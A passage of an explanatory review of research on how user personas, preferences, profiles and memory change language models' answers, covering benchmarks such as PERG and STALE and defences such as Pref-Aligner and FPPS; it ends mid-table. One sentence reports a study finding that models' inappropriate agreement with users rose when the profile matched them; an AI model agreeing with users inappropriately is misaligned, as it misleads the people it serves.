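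Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't test why only these two models benefited. The rules may be hard to follow, because a model has to identify which of its persona's attributes contribute to the task and act as if the others were absent, while also solving the problem. For a small model, the rules may only make the prompt longer and more confusing. The two-step prompts add another risk, since a model that can't recognise a correct first answer may replace it with a wrong one. With only two models benefiting, it is also uncertain whether size was the reason.

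The researchers also wanted relevant attributes to have their proper effect, so that a persona with a graduate degree does better than one with primary schooling. The defence often made even the large models worse at this, especially with the two-step prompts. The researchers attribute this to the anchoring that was supposed to help, because a model with its own good answer in context is less able to give the answer of someone who knows less. This side effect would hardly matter for an assistant, which should not give less accurate answers to users with less schooling.

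For the same reason, the second rule, which ties the answers to the persona's knowledge, would be a mistake in a prompt about users. Only the rule about attributes that don't contribute can be used there unchanged.

In these tests there was also a much simpler remedy, which is to delete the name. None of the 27 tasks needed it.

### When part of the profile is needed

Deleting the persona is no solution when the task depends on it. In opinion prediction, for example, a model receives a profile of a survey respondent and has to predict which answer that person chose. The profile serves as an assigned persona, since the model answers on behalf of the person described. Without a profile, the model can only guess what people in general think, but most profiles also contain facts that are irrelevant to the question.

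*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Opinions through Persona Selection* (Do, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of the problem. Its revised version uses ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 model) and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. The researchers took 197 survey questions about guns, each with a respondent described by twelve attributes such as age, race, citizenship and political ideology. Two students and ChatGPT decided by majority vote whether each attribute was relevant to the question. The models then predicted the answers from the relevant attributes alone, and again with irrelevant ones added.

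A single irrelevant attribute changed 30% of ChatGPT's predictions and 40% of Llama's. But accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, from 37.56% to 35.53% for ChatGPT and from 26.39% to 24.36% for Llama.

ChatGPT changed about 59 of its 197 predictions and ended up with four fewer correct answers. Llama changed about 79 and also ended up with four fewer. The net loss was small because most predictions were wrong to begin with, so many changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, and others cancelled out. A net loss of four can't be statistically significant, because even in the most extreme case, four losses and no gains, it would happen by chance one time in eight.

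The 30% and 40% are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the models' predictions change when the profile stays the same. The researchers combined five sampled answers per question, which reduces this variation, but they don't report how much remained.

The losses grew with the number of irrelevant attributes. With all of them included, ChatGPT lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.6. A similar test used the respondent's earlier survey answers, treating the eight most similar in topic as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. With three irrelevant answers, ChatGPT lost 3.6 points and Llama 5.6. These differences are small, and their consistent direction is better evidence than any one of them.

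Do and colleagues propose a remedy with four steps, which they call Chain-of-Opinion:

1. The model goes through the attributes, considers whether each one helps to predict the answer, and discards those that don't.
2. It ranks the person's earlier survey answers by how useful they are and keeps the top eight.
3. It infers the person's values from the remaining attributes and their beliefs from the remaining answers, and then makes a prediction.
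4. It repeats the prediction with ten and twelve earlier answers, and the most frequent prediction wins.

They tested this on 5,603 questions from 375 respondents, across 15 topics. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The unfiltered profile contains all twelve attributes and the eight earlier answers closest in topic to the question. The filtered profile is the same, except that the model has first discarded attributes, as in step 1.

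| Model | No profile | Unfiltered profile | Filtered profile | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.60 | 50.22 | 50.64 | 52.66 |
| ChatGPT-Instruct | 44.91 | 51.95 | 52.63 | 53.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.24 | 44.16 | 44.99 | 54.40 |

Filtering the attributes added 0.4 to 0.8 points, compared with the 3 to 7 points gained from having a profile at all. When the model had also picked the earlier answers itself, the filter added less than 0.2 points for the two ChatGPT models and lowered Mistral's score by 0.6 points. Most of Mistral's large improvement came from reasoning before answering, since a plain request to think step by step had already raised its score to 52.25%.

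Ranking the earlier answers helped a little more than filtering attributes, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. For both ChatGPT models, the ranking by usefulness had almost no correlation with a ranking by topic similarity. For one question about guns, an answer about how common guns were where the person grew up ranked higher by similarity, while the model ranked an answer about the person's attitude to gun safety higher. The *LUCid* benchmark showed the same weakness of topic similarity in the memory of assistants.

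The models also differed in how many of the twelve attributes they kept, with ChatGPT averaging fewer than five and Mistral almost nine. They removed citizenship most often, followed by race. Do and colleagues suggest that these attributes may not predict opinions in this data, or that the models remove them because they are sensitive. If sensitivity is the reason, the filter could discard race even when it is relevant, such as for a question about racial discrimination.

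Asking the models to revise their predictions hurt here too, lowering the accuracy of all three by 7 to 9 points, to below their accuracy with no profile. This fits the failure of two-step prompts in the smaller models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested, although the prompts were different.

### Choosing attributes with survey data

If models are mediocre at identifying relevant attributes, one alternative is to select them using data. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of choosing five attributes for a persona. The comparison used four large surveys from Germany and the United States, with 20 questions to predict from each, and six Llama and Qwen models of different sizes.

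In two of the methods, a model chose the attributes, either by picking five from a list or by scoring each one from 0 to 100. A third method took the five attributes most strongly correlated with the survey answers to the question, and a fourth took the five that contributed most to a conventional statistical model trained to predict those answers. The remaining methods chose the attributes whose wording was closest to the question's, or those on which respondents differed most.

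The two methods based on how the attributes related to the answers worked best. Their personas produced a distribution of answers closer to the real one than personas built from the models' own choices. This is a little surprising, because one might expect a model to be able to identify which attributes are useful to it.

The models' choices were also inconsistent. Fröhling and colleagues repeated the selection up to 100 times with the attributes listed in different orders. The smallest models chose the same attribute as most important in only about 15% of runs, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 57%. If an assistant uses a model to judge which user details are relevant, those judgements may be just as unstable, and the assistant has no survey data from which to compute correlations instead.

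Personas worked better on contested questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, than on questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. Without personas, models did better on the questions where nearly everyone agrees. A model's default answer tends to be the majority's answer, so on these questions it is already right for almost everybody, and adding an attribute can only move it away from that answer. Even attributes chosen from survey data seem to have had this effect. An attribute can therefore describe a person well and still be irrelevant to a question, because there is almost no disagreement for it to explain.

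The study doesn't show how much the careful selection helped, because it didn't test personas with five random attributes or with all of them. The score compares distributions of answers, and a model that gets the same prompt thousands of times will tend to repeat one answer. Even random attributes might therefore improve the score by making the answers more varied.

Other work suggests that a fixed set of attributes is unreliable for predicting people's survey answers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same eight facts about each American respondent for every question, including age, income, religion and ethnicity. Over more than 70,000 predictions, the profiles brought no clear overall improvement and often made the predictions worse. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions,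 and much of the decline came from a few questions and some underrepresented groups. The models were small or old (Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B), so better ones might use the same facts more effectively. However, *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that prompts with only age and gender predicted how often people click on e-mails better than prompts without personas.

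In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that a list of the attributes that distort a model's answers can be worked out once and reused. They varied 57 attributes one at a time and measured how far each one shifted a model's preference between two answers, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In OLMo-3, an early stage of this training strengthened most of these effects but weakened those of gender.

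Within OLMo-3, the pattern of changes helped predict the effects on new questions. But in 40 of the 42 model pairings tested, applying one model's pattern to another gave worse predictions than assuming that training had scaled every attribute's effect by the same factor. A more flexible way of transferring the pattern avoided most of this loss but brought no significant benefit. Rewording the prompt also made the old pattern less predictive, and measuring the effects again gave better predictions in all six cases tested. A developer who finds that citizenship distorts one model's answers would therefore have to check again after changing the model, and probably after rewriting the prompt.

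## Irrelevant preferences, and answering before adapting

Users often tell an assistant how they like their answers, for example short or with plenty of background. Such a preference, unlike a favourite colour, applies to almost any question, but it should change only how the model presents the answer. In November 2025, Okite and colleagues published PERG (Personalized Evaluation of Robustness in Generation), a benchmark that applies their definition of robustness to both relevant and irrelevant preferences. They also tested a defence in which the model answers the question before it sees any preference.

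### The questions and the preferences

PERG contains 7,208 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 5,170 are exam questions from MMLU, mostly in subjects that require reasoning, such as physics, law and medicine. Another 1,221 come from CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday situations, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions.

To get relevant preferences, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for preferences that might affect how a model presents its answer but not the answer itself. They kept between 11 and 14 for each question set and paired every question with one of them. A typical preference is for straightforward and concise responses.

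The irrelevant preferences come from PrefEval, an existing collection, and are the same five for every question. In three of them, the user wants vegan skincare, dislikes team-building retreats and avoids educational websites that charge a subscription. The other two contradict each other, since the user dislikes self-paced learning in one and prefers it in the other.

Each model answered the questions both without a preference and with one relevant preference. Some models also answered them with the five irrelevant preferences, and with a mixed list that had the relevant preference third among the irrelevant ones.

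The standard prompt ended with the instruction "Tailor your answer to their preference". The researchers probably used it for the irrelevant preferences too. If so, they would have told the model to adapt a physics answer to a user's skincare preferences. Some of the failures may then come from the model following this instruction, and an assistant with a more careful prompt might do better.

### Four measures of robustness

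Let A be the set of questions that a model answers correctly without a preference, and B the set that it answers correctly with one. Okite and colleagues report four numbers, all of which are better when lower:

- Breakage rate is the share of questions in A that the model gets wrong with a preference, or 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A|.
- Alignment failure is the share of questions in A where the response doesn't follow the relevant preference.
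- Robustness error is the share of questions in A where the response is wrong, doesn't follow the preference, or both.
- Performance variation is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. It counts changes in both directions, as a share of the questions that the model answered correctly at least once.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without a preference and 78 with one, and gets 74 right both times. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, but the preference breaks six correct answers and repairs four wrong ones. Breakage is 6 in 80, or 7.5%. Of the 84 questions the model gets right at least once, ten change, so performance variation is 11.9%.

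If eight of the 80 responses ignored the preference, alignment failure would be 10%. If two of those eight were among the six broken answers, 12 responses would have failed in at least one way, and robustness error would be 15%.

GPT-4o mini judged whether a response followed the preference, and it agreed closely with the majority vote of four human raters on 200 examples. Irrelevant preferences give the model nothing to follow, so for them robustness error is the same as breakage.

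### How often preferences broke correct answers

With one relevant preference, GPT-4.1 got 5.0% of its previously correct answers wrong. The rate was 5.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.5% for GPT-4o mini and 26.3% for Mistral-7B. GPT-4.1 followed the preference almost every time, with an alignment failure of 0.6%, so nearly all of its robustness error came from wrong answers.

Larger models did better within the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. In the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion one, breaking 19.6% of its answers compared with 16.4%. Turning on reasoning mode lowered the larger model's rate to 10.6% but raised the smaller one's to 18.4%.

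A harmless preference can lead a model to a wrong answer. One question asked where people have to carry books all day, and the correct option was a university. When the user had a "strong aversion" to uncreative responses, a model chose "large city" and made up a story about a book-loving superhero. Another question asked whether evil spirits can possess people. A model that had correctly answered no switched to yes when the user wanted context and background, after discussing the belief in possession across many cultures.

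Breakage overstates the loss of accuracy, because it leaves out the answers that a preference repairs. The net change follows from two of the measures:

|B| / |A| = (1 − breakage) / (1 − variation) − breakage

In the example above, this gives 0.925 / 0.881 − 0.075 = 0.975, which is 78 divided by 80. For GPT-4.1, with a variation of 8.5%, it gives 0.988. The model had only about 1% fewer correct answers with a preference than without, because newly correct answers offset most of its 5% breakage. Mistral-7B, with a variation of 34.6%, had about 14% fewer correct answers.

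All of these models date from April 2025 or earlier. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen families, and found that a user profile lowered accuracy on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and a set of school arithmetic problems by up to 4.3%. This figure is net of wrong answers that became correct, so the share of correct answers that became wrong was probably larger.

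### Reasoning and self-critique

Okite and colleagues tried several prompts that might make models more careful. A chain-of-thought prompt told the model to think step by step and give a response that was both correct and suited to the preference. Llama 3.3 70B's breakage hardly changed, going from 5.6% to 5.8%. Mistral-7B's fell from 26.3% to 17.6%, though the model followed preferences less often. Janus-7B's rose sharply, from 21.9% to 34.7%.

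With the self-critique prompt, the model wrote an answer, checked it for accuracy and fit with the preference, and then revised it. Llama 3.3 70B's breakage was 6.0%, again slightly worse than with no special prompt, but Mistral-7B's robustness error fell from 33.8% to 26.5%. One weakness of this method is that the model sees the preference before it writes its first answer, so the answer it checks may already be wrong.

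### Adding irrelevant preferences

Five models went through all three settings with the standard prompt. The table shows breakage and alignment failure in percent.

| Model | Breakage, relevant | Breakage, mixed | Breakage, irrelevant | Alignment failure, relevant | Alignment failure, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 18.8 | 20.6 | 7.6 | 13.7 |
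| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.3 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 12.9 | 35.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 12.4 | 34.1 |
| Janus-7B | 21.9 | 43.9 | 44.1 | 19.5 | 78.2 |

For most models, the irrelevant preferences hurt personalization more than accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B failed to follow the relevant preference in 4.4% of cases when that was the only preference and in 15.9% when it was one of six. If a user fills a settings page with unrelated preferences, the assistant may therefore overlook the relevant one.

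Janus-7B is the exception. Its breakage doubled when irrelevant preferences were present, and it followed the relevant one only about a fifth of the time, despite its extra training on user preferences. Okite and colleagues conclude that training a model on preference data isn't enough to make it robust.

The evidence for this comes from a single model, and some of the data look wrong. On CommonsenseQA, four of the five models had a performance variation of 74% to 80% with irrelevant preferences. Combined with Llama 3.1 8B's breakage, a variation that high would mean the model answered more than twice as many questions correctly with irrelevant preferences as with none, so there may have been an error in the baseline. The MMLU results look more trustworthy. Janus-7B's breakage rose from 24.7% to 51.3% on MMLU, but only from 14.2% to 18.2% on TruthfulQA.

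Janus-7B also seems to depend on having a relevant preference. Judging by the measures, it got about a fifth more MMLU questions right with one than with none. Its training examples included descriptions of what a user wanted, so it may have learned to depend on a useful description and to use whatever text appears where the description usually goes.

### Does relevance matter, or any added text?

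Llama 3.3 70B broke 5.6% of its answers with a relevant preference and 5.5% with irrelevant ones. Mistral-7B did better with irrelevant preferences than with relevant ones, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse. If irrelevance were the main cause of the wrong answers, all three models should have done worse with irrelevant preferences.

One possibility is that any additional text changes some answers. Llama 3.3 70B's results fit this well. For every 100 answers it originally got right, adding a relevant preference made between five and six wrong and corrected between four and five others that had been wrong. Such similar numbers would be expected if any change to the prompt changed the answers to a few borderline questions.

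The experiment can't settle this, partly because the model received one relevant preference but five irrelevant ones, so the two settings also differ in length. Perhaps one irrelevant preference does less harm than one relevant preference, and the extra text causes the rest of the harm.

Like the experiment with names and colours, this one needs a control with neutral text of the same length, such as a library's opening hours, and no instruction to tailor the answer to that text. If breakage stayed at about 5.5%, the content of the preferences would hardly matter for this model. The relevant and irrelevant settings should also have the same number of preferences.

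There is some evidence that a preference's content matters. On TruthfulQA, preferences for context or step-by-step thinking broke more answers than preferences for clarity did in most models. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) looked at the probabilities of individual words. In one case, a user asked for help with a moody cat, and the stored preference was for a lively home with many guests. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the preference, but became much more likely with it. This shows how irrelevant material gets into an answer, but not whether it makes the answer wrong.

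General sensitivity to the prompt probably causes most of the breakage in the strongest models in PERG. It can't explain why Janus-7B's MMLU breakage doubled, although using five preferences instead of one may have contributed to the increase.

### Answering first and editing afterwards

Whatever the cause, a preference can't affect an answer that the model writes without seeing it. Okite and colleagues built a defence on this idea, which they call Pref-Aligner. It works in two steps:

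1. The model receives only the question, with an instruction to be accurate, unbiased and helpful, and writes an answer.
2. A second call to the same model receives the question, the first answer and the user's preferences. Its instructions are to adjust the answer if a preference is relevant, without answering the question again, and otherwise to return it unchanged.

For example, if the first answer is a long worked solution and the user likes brevity, the second step can cut it down to the result. The model has already finished reasoning by then, so shortening the answer can't remove any reasoning it needs.

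For Llama 3.3 70B, breakage fell sharply in all three settings:

| Method | Relevant | Mixed | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 5.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Pref-Aligner | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

(The paper's text gives 1.3% for the relevant setting instead of 1.1%, which makes no practical difference.)

This result is less surprising than it looks because the models always picked their most likely next word. The first step should therefore give the same answer as the no-preference baseline, and only the second step can make it worse. A system that ignored every preference would score 0%. When preferences are irrelevant, the second step should change nothing, so the remaining 1.2% comes from unnecessary edits.

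The gain in accuracy is also small for this model. By the formula above, Llama 3.3 70B had 0.9% fewer correct answers with a relevant preference under the standard prompt and 0.6% fewer with Pref-Aligner. Pref-Aligner mainly makes answers more stable. Far fewer users lose a correct answer because of their preferences, but the preferences also no longer correct many wrong answers.

Okite and colleagues highlight four models for which Pref-Aligner reduced robustness error by 13% to 46%. Their full results include three more models, listed last in this table, for which it worked less well. All figures are for one relevant preference.

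| Model | Breakage | Alignment failure | Robustness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 → 1.1 | 4.4 → 5.6 | 9.0 → 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.8 → 3.7 | 3.2 → 3.6 | 12.6 → 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 → 12.5 | 7.6 → 7.0 | 20.9 → 18.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.3 → 14.9 | 12.9 → 5.3 | 26.1 → 18.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 → 30.9 | 12.4 → 4.2 | 33.8 → 33.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4 → 2.4 | 7.2 → 26.1 | 20.5 → 27.4 |
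| Janus-7B | 21.9 → 5.2 | 19.5 → 87.4 | 34.6 → 88.9 |

Janus-7B kept most of its correct answers, but in 87% of cases it didn't adapt them to the user. Qwen3 8B had a milder version of the same problem. Mistral-7B had the opposite problem. Its second step broke 31% of its correct answers, even when all the preferences were irrelevant and it should have changed nothing. A small model may damage the answer while copying it into the structured data format that the second step requires, but this is a guess.

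The two-step prompts that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested also failed in smaller models. In *TriAlign*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) cite that study to argue that prompting mainly helps very large models and that developers should train models instead. But Pref-Aligner nearly halved the robustness error of the smaller Gemma 2 9B. A developer would have to test the method on each model before relying on it.

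Pref-Aligner also worked on questions without answer options. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's breakage from 23.8% to 9.4% and its alignment failure from 46.6% to 7.6%. The benefit may well be larger when a model must write a long solution, because a preference then has more chances to interfere with the reasoning.

### Deciding and editing in one call

In Pref-Aligner's second step, the model decides whether a preference is relevant and edits the answer in the same call. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, give a reason to separate the two. They found that models are good at judging whether a stored preference applies when that is their only task. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of the preferences that didn't apply. But when it was writing a response, a judge model rated the presence of those same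 preferences at 9.44 out of 10.

To find out why, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned toward using a preference:

s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

They compared three prompts. The first asked only for the decision, the second asked for the decision and then the fixed phrase "Task completed.", and the third asked for the decision and then a personalized answer. Only the third consistently moved the score toward "Apply", although the models hadn't written any of the answer yet. The models still distinguished the two kinds of preference about as well as before, but they were more likely to use both.

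Making the decision in a separate call reduced the unwanted use of preferences in most of their tests. The few exceptions were mainly when smaller models had to infer the preferences from earlier conversations. These tests measured whether preferences appeared in the response, not factual accuracy, but they suggest that Pref-Aligner's second step may edit too often and that a version with three calls (answer, decide, edit) might work better. Okite and colleagues didn't test this version, and their accuracy score wouldn't detect unnecessary edits that leave the answer correct.

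Another option is to train the editor. In *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (Hao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a general model writes a generic answer, then a separate, smaller system finds relevant examples of the user's past writing and rewrites the answer to match. The editor learns from examples of such rewrites, then from rewards for good results. Hao and colleagues report that on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing and classification, this beat methods that put the user's history straight into the prompt. But LaMP doesn't check whether answers are factually correct, so the result doesn't show that a trained editor preserves the facts.

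### The cost, and answers that depend on the user

Pref-Aligner needs two model calls per question. The second call reads the first answer and writes it out again even when nothing needs changing, which roughly doubles the text the model generates. The user also has to wait for the first answer to finish before any of the final one can appear. When no preference applies, the second call could reply "no change" instead, or a relevance gate could skip it altogether. Okite and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs to become more efficient.

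A more serious limitation is that the first answer may be wrong for the user. When a child asks about a painkiller, for example, the first step doesn't have the user's age and is likely to give an adult dose. The second step has instructions not to answer the question again, so it may only rewrite the adult dose in simpler words. PERG can't detect this problem because it includes only preferences that leave the correct answer unchanged.

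*When Personalization Misleads* shows the same trade-off for assistants that can access a user's history. Without that history, a model answers factual questions correctly but fails on questions about the user, such as those that depend on what they said earlier. Sending a question to a persona-free model has the same drawback.

In some cases, the missing information also affects safety. Wu et al. (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, built a system that asks users about their background before answering, averaging 2.7 questions per conversation. It raised safety scores by up to 31.6% compared with six ordinary models. An assistant that always answers first would lose this benefit unless its second step could replace the answer completely. Allowing that would bring back the risk of replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

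## Profiles that are wrong or point to a wrong answer

PERG assumed that the user really held every preference in the profile. A deployed assistant can't assume this, because software often writes the profile. Some entries are false from the start, such as a note that a user "is learning French", inferred from a single translation request. Others were true when the assistant stored them but are now out of date. Even an accurate, current profile can lead the model toward a false answer, for instance when the user once discussed something that resembles the subject of a factual question.

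A relevance gate lets false and outdated entries through because it checks whether an entry matters to the question, not whether it is true. If a user asks for a recipe, even a perfect gate would let through a false note that they are vegan. If the question is factual, a perfect gate would block a true but misleading fact about the user, since a good answer doesn't depend on it. But many real gates compare topics, so they will probably let through an old conversation on the same topic as the question.

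### Guessing who the user is

Models can form a false picture of a user even without a stored profile, because they guess from the conversation. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied this with 14,000 artificial conversations. In each, the user introduced themselves and then made six requests for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some users stated their age, gender, race or socio-economic status in the introduction. Some of these users then asked about topics that clashed with stereotypes of their group, as when a man asked about clothing design and other stereotypically female hobbies.

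The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read from a model's internal activity which group it assumed the user belonged to. They tested versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When users gave no information about themselves, all three models inferred a group from the stereotypes, especially for gender and race. For several groups, models followed the stereotypes even when the user had stated a different identity. All three made assumptions that contradicted the user's stated gender.

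These conversations are harder than most real ones because all six requests pointed to the same stereotype. With neutral topics, the models mostly kept the identity the user had stated, although by the end Gemma rated the stated gender as most probable in only 69% of conversations. The probe also measures only what a model assumes about a user, not whether a wrong assumption made the advice worse.

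### The same persona through six cues

The effect of an assumption about the user depends partly on how the model receives the information. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same personas in six ways. Four of these used either a name or an explicit statement such as "I am 27 years old", placed in the system prompt or in the user's message. The other two used an earlier conversation, which came either from real people or from a language model.

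Each of the ten personas specified only a gender, a race or ethnicity, or an age. The 1,666 questions included requests for medical, legal and salary advice, and questions about whether a medical claim was true. Two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, along with GPT-4o mini, produced more than 10 million responses in total.

Results for different cues were highly correlated overall (0.91 to 0.96), but the cues led to different conclusions about which groups the models treated differently. Weeber and colleagues tested each cue for significant differences between personas in 24 combinations of a task and an attribute. Names in the system prompt produced a difference in 1 of the 24, real conversations in 9, and explicit statements in the user's message in 20. Another cue reproduced exactly the same pattern as real conversations in only 2 of those 9.

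In their medical example, the user asks whether someone who has had blurred vision for a week should go to the emergency room. Gemma 3 27B said yes without a persona, and also after an earlier conversation with a man, a woman or a non-binary person. It said no when the user's message stated any of the three genders. It said yes when given a typically male name, but no when given a typically female or unisex one. A man with a typically male name would therefore get a yes if the software passed on his name and a no if he stated his gender. This is one question to one model, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

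The results for conversations are also less certain than you'd expect from the number of responses. Each persona was based on only five conversations, with no control for topic, so a difference between two groups might come from what those few people happened to talk about.

Still, the strong effect of explicit statements makes false profiles a concern, because memory software turns weak cues into explicit statements. If it reads a few messages, guesses that the user is in their sixties and stores "the user is 65 years old", the model may react more strongly to that statement than it would have to the messages. In the experiment, models told older people to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often, but only when the prompt stated their age. Doctors had checked that the right answers to these questions didn't depend on who was asking, although Weeber and colleagues acknowledge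 that some symptoms mean different things in different groups. They didn't test stored guesses, so the danger is an inference from their results.

### Someone else's profile

Researchers can deliberately give a model a false profile by using another person's. Ideally, they would compare the results with those from the correct profile and from no profile. Such experiments seem to be rare, and the main ones test how well a model predicts a person's choices, not whether it gets facts right.

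In *PRIME*, Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025) used discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. The model had to pick, from dozens of replies, the one that had changed the mind of the post's author. Their personalization system, also called PRIME, learns from each author's past discussions by training a small set of extra model weights. The researchers then replaced an author's weights and profile summary with those of another author, at one of four levels of similarity ranging from very similar to dissimilar.

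Replacing the author's own profile always lowered performance. Similar authors' profiles lowered it most, and performance partly recovered as the profiles became less similar. The researchers suggest that a similar person's profile seems to apply, so the model confidently uses the wrong preferences. They think a very different person's profile has little to do with the question, so the model falls back on general knowledge. If they are right, a relevance gate would stop the less harmful profiles and let the most harmful ones through. But the test set had only 41 authors, and the researchers didn't test their explanation separately.

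Even with a dissimilar author's profile, PRIME did better than the unpersonalized model. The researchers attribute this partly to PRIME's training in reasoning, which the unpersonalized model didn't have, so the comparison can't show how much harm the wrong profile did.

Two other studies also found that the wrong person's history is worse than the right one's. In *HEART-Bench* (2026), models predict what a particular character would decide in a given situation. With another character's memories, the models averaged 23.5%, worse than guessing. Even randomly chosen memories of the right character worked better. *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization* (2024) found that random items from the user's own history were more useful than random items from other users.

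A wrong profile doesn't make every problem worse. For example, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) found that models' inappropriate agreement with users rose most when the profile matched the user.

None of these experiments tested a profile that was correct except for one false fact, although extraction software probably gets one fact wrong more often than it mixes up two people. Such an error may do less damage because most of the profile is still right, but it may also be harder for the model to detect.

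### Profiles that were true once

Users rarely say when a stored fact is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day, then months later says they have broken a leg and asks how to recover. They never mention cycling again, but the assistant should no longer plan a commute by bike.

The benchmark contains 400 such changes, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each change comes with three questions. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if it does, for example a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a weekly commute plan, that a model can answer well only if it takes the change into account.

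The table shows the percentage of successful responses, averaged over changes to the stored fact itself (the user moves to another city) and changes that affect it indirectly (the broken leg).

| System | Direct question | Outdated premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
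| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a fact as outdated when asked about it, but accepted it in most cases when the request assumed it was still true. Users can easily make such requests themselves, for instance out of habit.

LightMem, a memory system that stores and retrieves facts about the user, kept both the old and the new information without determining which was current. For the direct questions, it retrieved the new information in 77.5% of cases but ranked the old information first in 88.2%. When the request assumed the old fact, responses were wrong 99% of the time, even when LightMem had retrieved the new one.

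Some of these changes are open to interpretation. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, after dry heat drove it indoors. The intended conclusion is that the user has moved away, but they could be on holiday. An assistant that updated its profile based on evidence like this would replace some true facts with false ones.

Preferences can also fade without any particular event. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 cases of a user's interest in a category over time. The user kept returning to the category in 77% of cases, and the interest faded in 13%. On questions about preferences that had changed, the best system, which used GPT-5.5, relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time.

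### True histories and false answers

*When Personalization Misleads* proposes an explanation for how a user's history can break a correct answer even when everything in it is true.

The proposed cause lies in the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at each layer of the network. Write h(x) for the hidden state with only the question x, and h(x, u) for the state when the user's history u is included. The history then causes a shift:

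v = h(x, u) − h(x)

The paper argues that this shift overlaps with the directions that represent facts, so a shift toward the user also moves the model away from the correct fact. It calls this entanglement. A shift at right angles to those directions would not affect factual recall.

The main evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B. The final-layer representations of its responses with and without the history differed more when the history led to a wrong answer. This is weak evidence for the cause, because a wrong answer contains different words from a right one, so the representations would differ more whatever caused the mistake.

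The paper's test set, PFQABench, pairs the long conversation histories of 500 users with two kinds of questions. Half require the user's history. The other half are factual questions that the researchers chose because they resemble the user's past conversations, which don't contain the answers. This choice makes the history especially likely to mislead a model, so errors should be rarer in ordinary use.

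Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.8% of the factual questions correctly with retrieved conversations in the prompt, compared with 12.0% to 17.6% with other ways of supplying the history. In a related test with three models, accuracy fell as the prompt included more of the history.

However, the prompt told the models to answer "based on the relevant chat history". A model that followed this instruction might reply that the history doesn't mention the subject, and the scoring would count that as a wrong answer. Many of the responses marked wrong may therefore contain no false statement. The main results also don't include scores without a history, so they don't show how much the history lowered accuracy.

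The same problem affects a simulation in which small models played students and larger ones played teachers. Students were about 10.5% less accurate when their teachers had a user history. But those teachers had instructions to answer concisely from the history, while the other teachers had instructions to explain in detail, step by step, for a beginner. The difference in instructions alone might explain the result.

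### Steering the model back to the facts

The paper's remedy, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), changes the hidden state while the model is answering:

1. The developers find the layer where adding a history most changes the probability of the correct answer.
2. A probe at that layer estimates the risk, p, that the history is interfering with a factual answer. It learns from questions that the history spoiled and questions that only the history made answerable.
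3. Depending on p, the method adjusts the hidden state.

The hard version subtracts the whole shift v if p is above a threshold. The soft version moves the state toward factual or personalized answering, in proportion to p − 0.5. The mixed version applies the hard version above the threshold and the soft version below it.

The table shows accuracy in percent with retrieved conversations.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, personal | Llama 3.1 8B, factual | Qwen2.5 14B, personal | Qwen2.5 14B, factual |
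|---|---|---|---|---|
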